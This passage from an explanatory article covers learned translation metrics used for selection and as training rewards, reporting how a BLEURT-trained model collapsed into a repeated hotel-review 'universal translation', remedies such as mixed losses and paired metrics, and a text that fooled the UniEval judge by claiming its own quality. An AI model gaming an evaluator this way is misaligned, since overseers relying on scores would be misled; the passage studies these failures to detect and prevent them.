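Suppose the candidates are "The shop closed in March", "The store closed in March" and "The shop opened in March". The metric gives the first two a similarity of 0.90, the first and third 0.50, and the second and third 0.45. The candidates' average similarities to the other two are then 0.70, 0.675 and 0.475, so the system picks the first. The method is slow with a neural metric, since 100 candidates require 9,900 comparisons for each sentence.

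In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2022) used BLEURT to select translations. Human raters preferred these to translations from ordinary decoding, which looks for the output to which the translation model assigns the highest probability. BLEU scored the ordinary translations higher, so a developer relying on it would have rejected what the raters judged to be an improvement.

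But selection also lets through errors that the metric misses. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) and Karpinska and colleagues both cite Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), who applied the method with COMET and found that COMET was insensitive to wrong numbers and names. If a metric scores 1979 and 1997 almost the same, a candidate with the wrong year can be selected because its wording is smoother.

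### Training on the metric's score

Training with a metric as the reward puts more pressure on it, because the translation model itself changes. Yan and colleagues used minimum risk training. For each source sentence $x$ with reference $y$, the model generates 12 candidates, and training reduces the expected loss

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = \sum_{(x, y)} \sum_{\hat{y}} P(\hat{y} \mid x; \theta) \, \Delta(\hat{y}, y)$$

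where $P$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ gives to candidate $\hat{y}$, and the loss $\Delta$ is lower when the metric's score is higher. Suppose that two candidates have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and losses of 0.4 and 0.2. The expected loss is 0.34. Moving both probabilities to 0.5 reduces it to 0.30, so training shifts probability toward the candidate that the metric prefers.

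The researchers first trained ordinary models to translate between English and German, Chinese or Finnish, then continued the training with one metric at a time. The table shows how the scores for English–German translation had changed when the training metric peaked. A fall of more than 100% means the score became negative.

| Training metric | BLEU | BERTScore | BLEURT-20 | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
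| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| COMET | −14.8% | −3.0% | +1.7% | +13.4% |
| BLEURT-20 | −100% | −107% | +15.0% | −435% |

The model tuned to score well on BLEURT often produced the same translation regardless of the source sentence. Its most frequent output, a German text that praises a hotel's location and friendly staff twice in slightly different words, appeared 689 times in a test set of 3,003 sentences. A version that differed only in the capitalization of one letter appeared another 386 times, so the two made up more than a third of the output.

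On BLEURT-20's scale, a perfect output scores 1. The hotel text scored 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you". Yan and colleagues call it a universal translation because it scores well against almost any reference.

The training data contained many similar hotel reviews, which made such sentences easy for the model to generate. Yan and colleagues suspect that this imbalance also affected BLEURT's own training data, but they did not retrain BLEURT to check. Google had trained BLEURT-20 to give low scores to strings of random tokens. The hotel text is mostly real German, which may be why that training did not help.

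Training with BLEURT caused no collapse when the model translated into English, and COMET's scores rose along with BLEURT's. When the model translated out of English, the other metrics fell sharply. Training with BERTScore produced no universal translations, but this test was less severe because BERTScore barely rose and peaked within 300 training steps, whereas BLEURT's score rose for 5,750 steps in English–German.

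### Remedies and how well they worked

Yan and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the collapse, both on English–German. The first mixes the metric's loss with the ordinary training loss, which rewards the model for predicting the reference word by word:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{metric}} + (1 - \lambda) \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{words}}$$

The best results came with λ at 0.4 or 0.6, where BLEU and BERTScore stayed about level and the fine-tuned metrics improved. Stopping the BLEURT training before the collapse improved the fine-tuned metrics more, but lowered BLEU and BERTScore.

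The second remedy is to train on two metrics at once. Training on BLEURT and BERTScore together significantly improved scores on COMET and UniTE, another fine-tuned metric, and mostly preserved the n-gram and embedding-based scores. Training on BLEURT and COMET together raised both COMET and UniTE scores by about 14.5%.

To check for universal translations, the researchers measured the entropy of the output, which is low when the same sentences keep recurring. The human references had an entropy of 11.55 bits, the maximum for 3,003 sentences that are all different. Training on BLEURT alone reduced it to 6.58 bits, equivalent to about 100 different sentences used equally often. Training on either pair of metrics restored it to 11.55.

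The repeated sentences had therefore disappeared, but no human raters judged the translations, so the study doesn't establish that they were better. The rise in COMET scores is weak evidence of better translations when COMET was part of the reward. UniTE uses the same language model as COMET, so the two may share faults, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't reveal a defect that all the metrics share.

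Independent checks are therefore important. Lavie and colleagues warn developers not to evaluate a system with any metric used in its training, and their results with metric-tuned systems excluded suggest that the distortion can extend to related metrics. An n-gram metric is too crude to confirm a small improvement, but it takes little compute and can detect gross failures, as when BLEU fell to zero in the hotel case.

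In tests by He and colleagues, a similar trick worked on UniEval but not on ROUGE-L. UniEval, which asks a language model yes-or-no questions about a summary, gave 0.905 to a text that only claimed to be coherent, consistent and relevant. Real summaries averaged 0.864. ROUGE-L gave the same text 0.126, less than half of the real summaries' 0.286.
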